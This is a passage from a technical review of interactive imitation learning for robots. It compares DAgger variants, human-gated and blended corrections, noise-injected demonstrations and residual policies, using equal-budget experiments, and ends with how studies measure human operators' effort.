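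Reward-DAgger also requests help only after something has visibly gone wrong. That is fine when a block slips onto the table and a person can pick it up. But if the robot is carrying a glass, the decline in task progress that triggers the request comes too late to prevent it from breaking.

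## Experiments that give every method the same amount of expert data

In most tests of robot gates, the methods received different amounts of expert data, or nobody trained a comparison policy on an equal amount of ordinary demonstrations. Suppose a team starts with 10,000 demonstrated pairs and adds 10,000 answers from the learner's own runs. The learner now has twice as much data, and half of it comes from new situations, so either change could explain an improvement. To separate the two, the team can train one policy on N labels from the expert's runs and another on N labels from the learner's runs, keeping the network, the number of training updates and the test situations the same. If a few well-placed answers do beat full demonstrations, the second policy should perform better.

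### Retrieving an object from clutter

In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same amount of expert data and tested each on a simulated robot arm. Eleven objects crowd a space about 45 cm square, and the arm has to push them around until a gripper can grasp a target object. At each step the policy picks one of 16 short movements. The arm often hides objects from the camera, so the policy relies on what is visible, its memory of earlier steps and a forecast of how the pushes should go.

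The expert is a neural network with access to the exact position of every object. For each state, it gives a probability for each of the 16 movements, and the learner is trained to match all 16 probabilities. The policies were trained on 2,097 scenes. In the 511 test scenes, each object lay up to 15 mm from its forecast position in each direction. The results are averages over three training runs.

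| Source of the labels | Expert labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Expert's runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| DAgger, round 1 | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| DAgger, round 2 | 84,429 | 89.0% |
| DAgger, round 3 | 111,555 | 90.7% |

With 26,373 labels each, DAgger, which trains on the learner's states, was 21 points ahead of the policy trained only on demonstrations (95% confidence interval 18 to 24). With 111,555 labels each, DAgger was 12 points ahead (9.5 to 14.4). Even with four times as many labels, the demonstration-only policy was 9 points behind DAgger trained on the smaller set.

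The DAgger rows give a rough estimate of how much an answer could cost before demonstrations became the better choice. After round 1, DAgger had used the smaller demonstration set of 26,373 pairs plus 30,752 answers about the learner's states. The larger demonstration set contains 85,182 more pairs than the smaller one, but the policy trained on it did worse. The answers would therefore have been the better choice even if each one cost 2.8 times as much as a demonstrated pair, which is just below the forest drone's cost ratio of about 3.

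Most of the benefit came from the first round. Rounds 2 and 3 used another 54,430 labels and together added less than 4 points, and neither round's gain was clearly different from zero. A team paying for each label should probably have stopped after the first round.

With 26,373 demonstrated pairs, the policy ran out of its allotted moves in 18% of scenes and pushed an object out of the workspace in 15%. After three rounds of DAgger, these rates were 2% and 7%. The larger drop was in running out of moves, which suggests that the extra answers mainly taught the policy how to avoid getting stuck, much as Mario learned what to do when pressed up against an obstacle.

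This is strong evidence that the source of the labels matters, but weaker evidence about human queries. The expert is automated, and a person couldn't give 16 sensible probabilities for each of 26,373 states. The total comes to about 13 labels per training scene, which isn't small. Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested the final policy on a real arm, where it succeeded in 90% of 40 trials, but they didn't test a demonstration-only policy on the arm.

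### Experts who know more than the learner

In the clutter task, the expert sees objects that the learner can't. This might explain part of the large gain, because the learner can't copy decisions that depend on those objects and so drifts away from the expert's runs. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) tested how the value of interaction depends on what the expert knows.

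The task in these experiments is to manage bookings for a simulated clinic with four physicians. About 100 patients call one after another, and the policy has to assign each one to a physician or turn them away. The penalty is 200 for turning away an urgent patient and 50 for a routine one. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a policy that accepts every early caller runs out of space for them.

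The experts are optimisation programs given different information about the future. One has the exact list of future callers, another plans for a single forecast, and a third plans for up to 30 sampled futures at once. The researchers compared one-off training on the expert's own runs with DAgger. Both used 4,000 simulated booking sessions, or about 400,000 labels.

| What the expert knows about later calls | Average cost, demonstrations only | Average cost, DAgger |
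|---|---|---|
| Every call | 2,137 | 1,957 |
| A single forecast | 1,962 | 1,943 |
| 5 sampled futures | 1,758 | 1,748 |
| 30 sampled futures | 1,679 | 1,674 |

DAgger cut the cost by about 8% when the expert program was given every call in advance, and by less than 1% with each of the other experts. An expert with this information keeps just enough room for the urgent patients who will call later, so its demonstrations rarely show a badly overbooked clinic. A learner without the information fills the clinic too early and then has no example of what to do. DAgger provides one by running the expert again from the situation the learner has reached. The other experts don't have the future calls either, so their own runs already contain many of the awkward situations the learner will meet.

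Even the small gains may be partly an artefact of how the policies were selected. DAgger produced 400 policies, and Gawas and colleagues kept the one that did best in validation, while training without interaction produced only one policy per expert. Picking the best of 400 could easily account for an improvement of a fraction of a percent.

Changing the expert helped much more than adding interaction. Demonstrations from the program with 30 sampled futures gave a cost of 1,679, compared with 1,957 for DAgger with the all-knowing program. Interaction can teach the learner how to act after a mistake, but it can't give the learner the information it is missing. The same problem could arise when a person operates a robot while looking directly at the table but the robot has only a wrist camera. Giving the person the robot's view might then be a better first step than asking more questions.

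### The timing of a takeover

The value of a takeover also depends on when it starts, because that determines what the recording contains. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the starting time affects the final policy.

A robot might learn to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it down in the right place with the object at one angle, then face the same task with the object at another. The best time for the expert to take over is shortly before the grasp. If the expert takes over at the very start, much of the recording shows the drawer opening, which the robot can already do. If the expert takes over after the gripper has knocked the object away, the recording begins with the expert fixing that mistake.

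TimelyDAgger tries to find this moment with a monitor inside the policy. A vision-language-action model has one part that processes the images and the instruction, and another that generates actions. The monitor, called Bridge-PCA, uses the list of numbers that passes from the first part to the second. Before collecting new data, the system calculates these numbers for the original demonstrations and finds the main directions in which they vary. During a run, it then calculates

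score = ‖(I − P)(z − z̄)‖

where z is the current list of numbers, z̄ is the average over the demonstrations, and P is the projection onto the main directions. If the familiar values all lay close to a line, for example, the score would be the distance from that line. The expert takes over and finishes the episode when the score exceeds a threshold, which starts at a high percentile of the peak scores from successful runs.

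The system then adjusts the threshold according to what the expert does first. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late. If there is no reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, it probably came too early. The update is

new threshold = old threshold × e^(−ky)

where y is 1 for a late takeover, −1 for an early one and 0 if neither applies, and k sets the size of the change. With k = 0.1, a threshold of 10 would fall to 9.05 after a late takeover and rise to 11.05 after an early one. The expert doesn't have to do anything extra to provide this feedback.

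Zhao and colleagues also introduce the target-aligned supervision ratio, the share of recorded expert actions that go into the missing skill. To calculate it, they mark the relevant part of a successful expert run by hand and count the recorded actions that match it. If the whole task takes 120 actions and the new grasp takes 30 of them, a full demonstration scores 25%, while a takeover just before the grasp, with 60 actions left, scores 50%. Calculating the ratio requires knowing which skill is missing, which is easier in a designed experiment than on a robot that fails for unknown reasons.

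The simulations cover 11 tasks and three vision-language-action models in 15 combinations. Each model first learned its task under a narrow range of conditions, and then an object's position, angle or identity changed. A program supplied the expert actions, and within each setting every method trained on the same number of them. The table shows success under the changed conditions.

| Model | Task | Full demonstrations | Takeover after failure | Diff-DAgger | TimelyDAgger |
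|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Stack cube, green | 49% | 29% | 34% | 81% |
| π0.5 | Stack cube, red | 48% | 39% | 55% | 76% |
| π0.5 | Open drawer, handle | 46% | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| π0.5 | Open drawer, placement | 43% | 37% | 52% | 64% |
| π0.5 | Open drawer, pose | 42% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| π0.5 | Stack pyramid, green | 50% | 47% | 46% | 53% |
| π0.5 | Stack pyramid, red | 60% | 57% | 45% | 79% |
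| π0.5 | Stack pyramid, blue | 75% | 67% | 54% | 80% |
| π0.5 | Pick plane | 0% | 63% | 84% | 81% |
| π0.5 | YCB object | 48% | 49% | 42% | 52% |
| π0.5 | Eggplant | 47% | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Pick plane | 30% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| OpenVLA | Stack cube, green | 71% | 63% | 64% | 82% |
| X-VLA | Pick plane | 72% | 35% | 58% | 84% |
| X-VLA | Stack cube, green | 58% | 76% | 64% | 67% |

Takeover after failure did worse than full demonstrations in 12 of the 15 settings, and Diff-DAgger, the gate based on a diffusion policy's denoising loss, did worse in 8. TimelyDAgger beat full demonstrations in all 15 and had the best result in 13. The averages are 49% for full demonstrations, 47% for takeover after failure, 52% for Diff-DAgger and 70% for TimelyDAgger. Some gaps are only a few points and could be chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be. Collecting expert data on the learner's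 own runs is not enough by itself to beat full demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues label the failure-triggered column "Human-Gated DAgger", but no person took part in the simulations. A scripted rule handed over control when it detected a failure. A person watching the robot might step in sooner if they saw the gripper heading for the wrong place. The poor results are therefore evidence against late takeovers, and human supervisors could do better. The results also suggest that other gates triggered by visible trouble, such as Reward-DAgger's, may also perform poorly.

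The supervision ratio, the share of expert actions that cover the missing skill, fits this explanation. On π0.5's green-cube stacking task, the ratio was 24% for takeover after failure, 49% for full demonstrations and 88% for TimelyDAgger, and success rates followed the same order. Across the settings, the rank correlation between the ratio and success averaged 0.72, though each correlation rests on only four methods. The ratio is less useful for comparing tasks. Full demonstrations led to 43% success on the drawer-placement task with a ratio of only 17%, but to no successes on π0.5's plane task with a ratio of 27%.

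A separate experiment isolates the effect of timing. On the drawer task with a changed grasp, the expert took over at one of six fixed steps, again with equal numbers of expert actions. Policies trained on immediate takeovers, which amount to full demonstrations, succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for takeovers at step 80. This is the clearest result in the paper because it doesn't depend on how well a gate selects episodes. Better gates may also be possible, since TimelyDAgger reached 66% on what appears to be the same task. However, finding the best fixed step meant collecting data and training a policy for each candidate, which would use up the expert effort that gating is meant to save.

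The budget includes only the expert actions used in training. It excludes failed recoveries, and the researchers assumed that their program could finish the task from wherever it took over. With a person in charge, a late takeover might fail more often, and the budget would not include the time wasted.

In a test on a real robot, correction by a human supervisor did beat full demonstrations. The robot had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board, which the researchers had moved to two new positions. With the same limited number of expert actions for each method, TimelyDAgger did best at both positions, followed by human-gated correction and then full demonstrations. The missing skill comes at the end of this long task, so full demonstrations use many of the expert actions on picking up and passing the cable, which even a late correction avoids. The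 evidence is fairly weak, though, because the results come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials per method.

### Demonstrations that already contain recoveries

All these comparisons use demonstrations in which the expert does the task normally. A stronger alternative is to add noise to the expert's controls so that the demonstrations include recoveries. Zhang and colleagues analysed this remedy, and *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known version that records the expert's intended commands without the noise.

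The size and direction of the noise matter. Ideally, the noise would resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make, but nobody knows these in advance. DART estimates them in stages:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and the learner fits a policy to them.
2. The system compares the policy's actions with the expert's on recorded states, and calculates the average squared error for each control as well as how the errors vary together.
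3. It scales these errors up or down to match a guess at the final policy's error, and uses the result as the covariance of the noise.
4. The expert gives more demonstrations with this noise, and the learner trains on everything collected so far.

For example, suppose the average squared error is 4 for steering and 1 for speed. If the team expects squared errors to be three times as large when the policy drives alone, it sets the noise variance to 12 for steering and 3 for speed. The expert then has to correct steering the most, which is the control the policy imitates least accurately. The noise doesn't help if the policy can match the expert perfectly and has enough data.

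Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated walking robots, using a trained network as the expert. Each method collected one demonstration per round and kept 50 state-action pairs from it. DART matched DAgger on all four robots, while ordinary behaviour cloning fell short on two. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, DAgger's data-collection runs earned over 80% less reward than the expert's because a poor policy was in control, while DART's earned only 5% less. On a physical robot, DART could therefore reach the same final result with far fewer falls.

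In another test of DART, four people taught a robot to push food packages aside and reach a bottle of mustard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method, so every policy trained on 40. The success rate was 49% with ordinary demonstrations, 79% with noise based on three times the measured error, and 72% with noise based on six times. The larger noise may have made the robot hard to control. The test didn't include DAgger, so it doesn't show whether people should answer queries or give noisy demonstrations. It does show that a method can improve on ordinary demonstrations without letting the learner control the robot.

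A simpler form of noise may be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that equal random noise on every control worked as well as more elaborate iterative methods on one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, and was more reliable than DAgger and DART on Humanoid. Laskey and colleagues had got poor results from equal noise, but they used a fixed, untuned amount. Zhang and colleagues also recommend keeping some demonstrations free of noise, because they prove that a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep a lasting error when the noise shifts the robot away from the expert's normal path. Their favourable guarantee requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from disturbances. The dynamics of a robot pushing objects around a crowded table aren't very smooth, since a small change in a push can decide whether two objects touch.

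*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* combines both approaches. An expert corrects the policy when it gets into trouble, and the system later creates extra recoveries around the recorded corrections. It uses a diffusion policy's errors to estimate the amount of noise. First, it compares the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones to find which joints tend to be wrong and in which direction. Then it runs the policy in a simulator while pulling its actions towards the recording at 13 different strengths. It extrapolates from these runs to estimate how far the policy would stray with no pull.

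With this estimate, the system picks robot positions near the recorded path and calculates a smooth movement from each one back to the path. This requires no further expert queries, because the actions are joint positions and a simple controller can compute the return movement. Computing a recovery would be much harder if the mistake had also moved an object.

In a simulation of a three-jointed arm moving in a plane and reaching past obstacles, training on the corrections alone gave 79.9% success after one round and 87.3% after five. Adding calibrated noise to the same corrections gave 82.0% and 89.3%, with an average improvement of 2.8 points over the five rounds. The best fixed noise level did about as well, and even the smallest level tested came close, so calibration mainly saves tuning. The best level also fell as the policy improved, so a level that works in the first round may be too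 high by the fourth.

The gain was larger when a simulated arm had to reach an engine lever in a narrow space. Behaviour cloning succeeded 58.0% of the time, and a round of corrections left this almost unchanged at 57.4%. With calibrated noise, the same corrections gave 68.8%, though this fell to 63.4% after the second round. Each of the last two figures has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little opportunity for corrections. A path-planning program served as the expert in both tasks. The researchers added noise only around the corrections, so it is unclear how much they could have gained by adding it to their 500 original demonstrations and asking for no corrections.

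### When an answer is worth more than a demonstration

Noisy demonstrations can show how to recover from small errors, such as a gripper slightly out of place. They are unlikely to include situations that result from a series of similar mistakes, such as a clinic full of routine patients or a target object wedged behind three others. Querying the expert on the learner's own states should therefore be most valuable for these situations, provided the expert can still recover. The clutter experiment didn't include noisy demonstrations, which might have produced part of its 21-point gain without such queries. The same is true of STAGGER's savings on simulated walking robots.

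The expert's answer also has to contain the skill that the policy lacks. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used human operators and a real robot arm, and found that corrections alone can miss that skill. When the robot made a serious mistake, such as dropping an object, the operator corrected it, then put everything back and demonstrated the whole task from the same starting position. Each extra demonstration counted as one episode of the budget. On a task where the robot had to put a marker in a holder, success after one round was 38% with the extra demonstrations and 14% without them. After the second round, the rates were 47% and 48%. For a policy that still fails at the basic task, some full demonstrations from the situations where it fails seem to be a better use of the budget than more corrections. Once the policy can do most of the task, a well-timed correction avoids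 recording the parts it can already do.

Equal amounts of data can take very different amounts of a person's time to collect. In *HIL-UMI* (2026), human-gated correction on a real robot took 413 milliseconds of collection time per recorded frame. The paper's own method, which collects data without running the robot, took 73 milliseconds, and ordinary demonstrations took less still. Corrections in that set-up therefore took more than 5.6 times as long per frame as demonstrations. The clutter experiment showed that answers were worth about half that multiple of demonstration data.

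## Robot trials in which people correct the policy

Programs supplied most of the expert actions in the experiments so far. When people supply them, it also matters how they take control and how long they have to wait for something to go wrong.

### Full control for the person correcting

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger lowers the quality of human labels because it never gives the person proper control. When β is zero, the driver can't judge a turn without seeing its effect, as happened with the forest drone's pilot. When β is above zero, control switches at random, which feels like a lag in the steering, and people tend to overcorrect.

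HG-DAgger instead gives the person sole control when they judge that the car is in an unsafe situation, and they keep it until they choose to hand it back. The learner records only the person's actions during this time. On the real car, the person took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The method isn't suitable for systems that fail too quickly for a person to react.

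Takeovers also provide a way to set an uncertainty threshold. Like EnsembleDAgger, HG-DAgger measures uncertainty by the variance between several networks, here calculated for each control. The doubt in a state is

d = √(sum of the squared variances)

The system logs the doubt, d, each time the person takes over. The threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of the log, because the policies in use then were most like the final one. With eight takeovers, the last two at doubts of 0.3 and 0.5, τ would be 0.4. Kelly and colleagues used τ to assess the finished policy, not to decide who drove. In simulation, the policy crashed 12 times as often per metre when it started in states with doubt above τ, and left the road 20 times as often.

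The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 demonstrated pairs and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, so behaviour cloning received at least as many labels as HG-DAgger. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behaviour cloning or DAgger. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect the human labels had got worse.

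In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. But the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and the authors treat the results as a reason for further trials.

### Learning from the decision to step in

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also use the policy's actions before a takeover, which HG-DAgger ignores. They assume that a supervisor will leave the robot alone if it acts well enough, even if the supervisor would act differently. They therefore treat the policy's actions as good enough when nobody steps in, and the last few actions before a takeover as bad.

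The learner gives every action in every state a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. A threshold B, set to 0 in the experiments, separates good enough from bad. The loss adds up these penalties:

- for good-enough steps, max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- for steps just before a takeover, max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- for the person's own steps, λ times the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions a′

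Suppose the policy drives straight down a corridor and the score for that action is 0.4. If nobody steps in, the penalty is 0.4, and training lowers the score. If the person takes over a moment later, the penalty is 0, because the score already marks the action as bad. Suppose instead that the person steers left, which has a score of 0.3, while going straight has a score of 0.1. That comparison adds 0.2λ, and training lowers the score for left relative to the score for straight.

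Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn, with a supervisor who had trained to intervene consistently. Their method needed 311 steps of human control before the car reliably avoided collisions, while HG-DAgger needed only 223. Behaviour cloning still didn't reliably avoid collisions after 24 demonstrations, or 1,680 steps. The extra signal therefore didn't reduce the number of human actions needed on the real car, although it did in simulation. The final policy's steering was about 38% less jerky than HG-DAgger's. They attribute this to HG-DAgger's data, which consist largely of sharp recoveries and so teach its policy to weave.

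The simulations also varied how readily the expert stepped in. The policy learned best when the expert was moderately quick to intervene. An expert who intervened very readily did most of the driving, so the policy had few chances to make mistakes it could learn from, while one who was very slow to intervene provided hardly any data.

Robot arm tasks leave less room for error than driving. To put a pod into a coffee machine, the arm has to make a precise series of movements, and a small error makes the pod hit the rim. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calls such a series a bottleneck. People tend to take over as the robot enters a bottleneck and hand control back afterwards, so the takeovers show where the difficult parts are.

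Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps the policy's steps as well as the person's, but draws half of each training batch from the takeovers:

loss = ½ × (average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the person's steps) + ½ × (the same average over the policy's steps)

With 1,000 human steps and 9,000 policy steps, each human step has nine times the weight of a policy step. For the policy's steps, a is the action the policy took, so this half of the loss keeps the new policy close to the old one. Without it, retraining might change the robot's behaviour so much that it makes new mistakes, which nobody has corrected. Remote operators watched simulated arms in a web browser and corrected them with a smartphone. On threading and coffee-making tasks, the resulting policies did better than policies trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations.

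Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), applies weighting to robots that are already at work, with a person ready to step in. Its loss has the general form

loss = average of w × (error in copying the recorded action)

where the weight w depends on what the supervisor did. Leaving the robot alone is a sign of trust, and taking over is a sign that the trust has run out. Intervention Weighted Regression is a special case with one weight for human steps and another for policy steps.

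### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

More recent trials use robots with two arms, where taking over smoothly is a problem. In *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025), the operator holds a replica of the robot's arms. Motors keep the replica in the same pose as the robot while the policy is in control, so the operator can take over without making the robot jump and feel some of the forces on it.

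In the longest task, set in a toy kitchen, the robot had to open a cabinet, take out a tomato, put it in a pot and turn a dial. The team started with 15 demonstrations and added either more demonstrations or runs that the operator corrected.

| Runs in the dataset | Added runs | Steps under human control | All recorded steps | Success on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 8,491 | 8,491 | 5% |
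| 30 | Demonstrations | 16,654 | 16,654 | 5% |
| 30 | Corrected runs | About 9,900 | 15,162 | 20% |
| 45 | Demonstrations | 25,694 | 25,694 | 0% |
| 45 | Corrected runs | About 10,800 | 20,844 | 30% |

Corrections are a better use of human effort than demonstrations here, even if watching the robot is as much work as controlling it. The larger corrected dataset has 20,844 steps, fewer than the 25,694 steps of demonstrations that led to no successes.

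In two other tasks, the robot handled metal beams. After 12 demonstrations and two rounds of 12 corrected runs, it could pick up and place beams from 14 of 18 test positions, compared with 12 of 18 after 36 demonstrations. When the robot also had to drive to a distant bin, 10 demonstrations and two rounds of five corrected runs gave 91.7% success, compared with 58.3% for 20 demonstrations. However, the operators noticed which starting positions made the policy fail and chose those for the next runs. Full demonstrations from the same positions might have provided some of the same benefit. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, but in the Mulligan experiment, such demonstrations at first helped more than corrections did.

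*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prescribes how the operator should correct the robot. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the step that was going wrong. The run ends there so that the budget isn't spent on later steps that the robot reached with human help. Ordinary data contain few examples of moving back in this way. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, fewer than 4% of the runs included a recovery.

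The reasoning is that going back is easier to learn than getting the step right. To hang up a shirt, the robot has to get the collar onto the hanger precisely, but it can start a new attempt from many positions. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always go back, three attempts give a success rate of about 94%. TimelyDAgger instead treats a backwards movement at the start of a takeover as a sign that the expert was late. The two approaches suit different problems, because going back helps a robot that can already do the step some of the time but not one that has never learned it.

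Three real tasks took six, nine and ten rounds of corrections. On shirt-hanging, RaC's policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after five hours of human data, including the initial demonstrations. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The paper bases its claim of a tenfold saving in human data on this comparison, but the two teams used different robots and models. Hu and colleagues also compared RaC with collecting more full demonstrations on their own robot, and found a saving of at least twofold. This estimate is more reliable, but they were able to make the comparison on only one real task.

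RaC's budget also leaves out the time an operator spends watching runs that the robot completes without help, although these runs go into the training data in full. As the policy improves, more of the operator's time goes uncounted.

### Adding a small correction to the policy's action

A takeover replaces the policy's action completely. This can cause a jolt when the robot is pressing on something, because the person doesn't immediately apply the same force. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the policy keeps running while the person pushes the arm by a handle, and the system records how far they move it from where the policy was heading. A small second network, called a residual policy, learns this difference. The final command is

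command = original policy's action + residual policy's correction

Where nobody pushed, the learner usually records a correction of zero, which teaches the residual policy when to leave the original one alone.

The original policies each learned from 150 demonstrations, and the team collected a single batch of 50 correction episodes per task. A residual policy trained on these corrections raised success from 40% to 100% at standing books up on a shelf and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt onto two pulleys, with 20 trials each. When the corrections came from operators taking over completely, the residual policy's success rates were 45 and 30 points lower. Part of the gain came from the residual policy's ability to sense and control force, which the original policy lacked. The residual policy did 45 points better on the books and 20 points better on the belt than the best method without force.

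How the learner used the new data mattered as much as how people provided it. Retraining the original policy on all 200 episodes lowered its success by 2 points on the books and raised it by 5 on the belt, averaged over three kinds of new data, including full demonstrations from starting positions that made the policy fail. Fine-tuning on the new episodes alone made the policy worse. A residual policy that the team updated after every ten episodes became unstable and failed every test, while one trained once on the same amount of data passed every test. The method needs a reasonable starting point, and Xu and colleagues recommend a policy that already succeeds 10% to 20% of the time.

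Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also train a residual policy in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, but their robot stops and requests a demonstration of the last few centimetres. The system then adjusts the part of the robot's path before the takeover so that it leads smoothly into the person's movement. Each task had 100 initial runs and one batch of 50 corrections. The paper reports an average success rate of 77.2%, compared with 40.0% for the best alternative, but this includes two simulated tasks in which a program made the corrections. The table shows the three real tasks, with 50 trials for each entry.

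| Plug | Policy before corrections | HG-DAgger | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Residual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 4% | 16% | 0% | 10% | 22% |
| Two-pin | 68% | 36% | 36% | 28% | 96% |
| Three-pin | 28% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 82% |

On average, the real robot performed worse after HG-DAgger, retraining or fine-tuning than it had before any corrections. This version of HG-DAgger fine-tuned the policy on the 50 corrections alone, which may have made it forget much of what it had learned. That is a weakness of the training recipe more than of human takeovers. None of the methods received 50 extra full demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether corrections were a better use of the operator's time than demonstrations.

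Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, mix the two sets of actions directly. While the person is correcting, the robot carries out

action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

and the learner trains on this blend. With α at 0.5, if the person asks for 10 mm to the left and the policy for 4 mm, the arm moves 7 mm. The system lowers α, which gives the person more control, when the two disagree about direction, when the situation is unfamiliar or when the person pushes hard. In practice, α averaged about 0.5.

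For each of two real-robot tasks, the team started with 45 demonstrations and collected five rounds of 15 episodes with each method. Blended corrections gave 50% success at scooping almonds and 70% at putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 15% and 40% for HG-DAgger. Over both tasks, blending succeeded in 24 of 40 trials and HG-DAgger in 11 of 40, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact formula for α seems less important than blending itself. On a simulated coffee task, a fixed α of 0.5 gave 15% success after three rounds, while the full formula gave 27% and HG-DAgger 5%. This study doesn't compare blending with collecting extra demonstrations either.

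### Keeping or discarding the policy's own steps

When a person corrects part of a run, the policy has usually performed the other steps by itself. HG-DAgger discards those steps, while Intervention Weighted Regression keeps them. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared the two choices in *Pixel-UMI* using the same corrected runs, so the human effort was identical.

The robot has two arms, a moving base and a head camera. It first learns from people who do the task themselves while wearing a headset and using gripper-like tools with cameras. Recording these demonstrations doesn't require a robot, but they capture movements without the forces behind them. On tasks that involve a lot of pushing and pressing, a policy trained this way makes roughly the right motion but gets stuck.

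The team tested corrections on two tasks of this kind, folding a cardboard box (393 human demonstrations) and putting a jacket on a hanger (261). In each of two rounds, an operator corrected the robot until there were 60 successful runs per task, and the team then trained a new policy from scratch on all the data. The scores are average task progress over 20 trials per task, with partial credit for each completed stage.

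| Training data | Before corrections | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations and full corrected runs | 6.82% | 50.68% | 79.77% |
| Human demonstrations and corrections only | 6.82% | 47.27% | 69.77% |
| Full corrected runs only | – | – | 73.41% |

Most of the improvement came from the corrections, with or without the policy's own steps. After each round the robot got further through the task, so the next round's corrections could cover later stages. If a policy always fails at the first fold, the operator can't correct how it handles the last one. Liu and colleagues therefore expect longer tasks to need more rounds.

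Average progress was 3.4 points lower after the first round and 10 points lower after the second when the policy's own steps were discarded. These gaps suggest that keeping the steps helps, but they are not conclusive. If progress varied by about 30 points from trial to trial, the difference between two 40-trial averages would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. Still, keeping the steps takes no extra human work, since the operator has already watched them.

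It is less clear why the policy's own steps helped. Intervention Weighted Regression keeps them so that the new policy doesn't drift away from the old one. In Pixel-UMI they were also the only robot data for the parts of the task that nobody corrected, because the original demonstrations came from people's own hands. The bottom row of the table supports this second explanation, since leaving out every human demonstration lowered performance by 6.4 points, less than leaving out the policy's own steps. Adding an equal number of steps from ordinary robot demonstrations would test whether the policy's steps have any special value or the learner just needed more robot data.

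Smith and colleagues found the opposite on their real robot, where training on the policy's own segments made performance worse. They suspect the segments were low quality. Their original demonstrations also came from the robot itself, so the policy's steps may have added little except imperfect copies of movements the learner had already seen. RaC keeps the policy's steps only from runs the policy completed without help.

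Steps just before a correction are the riskiest to keep, since they often contain the mistake. Xu and colleagues got worse results when they gave these steps extra weight, and better results when they gave extra weight only to the moments after the correction began. Pixel-UMI kept the steps before corrections and still improved, but it used only runs that ended in success. A team with few robot demonstrations could reasonably start with full successful runs, then check whether removing the last second or two before each correction helps.

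### The operators and their time

The trials from RoboCopilot onwards cover two or three real tasks each, usually with a few skilled operators. Two of its authors were the operators in BlenDAgger's main experiments, and Smith and colleagues note that researchers often collect such data themselves. They also recruited 14 people with little experience of robots. Policies trained on the novices' corrections improved less than those trained on the experts', and on the almond task, the novices' HG-DAgger data reduced the success rate to 0%. Results from expert operators may therefore be a poor guide to what a warehouse worker or a patient at home could teach a robot.

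Counting the time operators spend watching could also change which method appears to need the least human time. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of its two-minute runs and each failure leads to a 30-second takeover. To collect ten takeovers, the operator has to watch about 50 runs, which takes 100 minutes and yields five minutes of recorded corrections. In the same time, they could have recorded about 50 full demonstrations. Most of these studies would report only the five minutes or the number of episodes. RoboCopilot's kitchen results still hold when all the watching time is counted, but RaC's twofold saving might not.

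If the robot can detect its own failures, the person doesn't have to watch it so closely. *ARMADA* (2025) uses automatic failure detection so that one person can help several robots. Over three rounds of evaluation, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA had more intervention to reduce, because it rewinds the robot after a failure and so needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round.

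The robot in Huang and colleagues' plug experiments predicts the forces it should measure and stops when the actual forces differ too much. This caught every failure in tests on real and simulated plugs, and on average 98.8% of the alarms were correct. However, it caught every failure because the team set a separate threshold for each task to ensure that it would. A new type of plug would need its own threshold, and someone would have to watch the robot fail a few times to set it, whereas Reward-DAgger used the same settings for all four of its robot tasks.

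## Studies of the people who answer: effort, attention and label quality

A count of queries can leave out the time people spend watching, as well as other kinds of effort. Researchers measure human effort in at least six ways, each of which omits part of the work.

| Count | What it adds up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State labels | Correct actions the person gives for single states | How long or hard each answer is |
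| Takeovers | Times the person takes control | How long each takeover lasts |
| Expert-controlled steps | Actions the person carries out | Watching, and working out what is going on |
| Switches of attention | Changes between the robot and other work | How much the person does between switches |
| Watching time | Minutes spent looking out for trouble | The corrections themselves |
| Total minutes | All the time the person can't use for anything else | How tiring or frustrating the work is |

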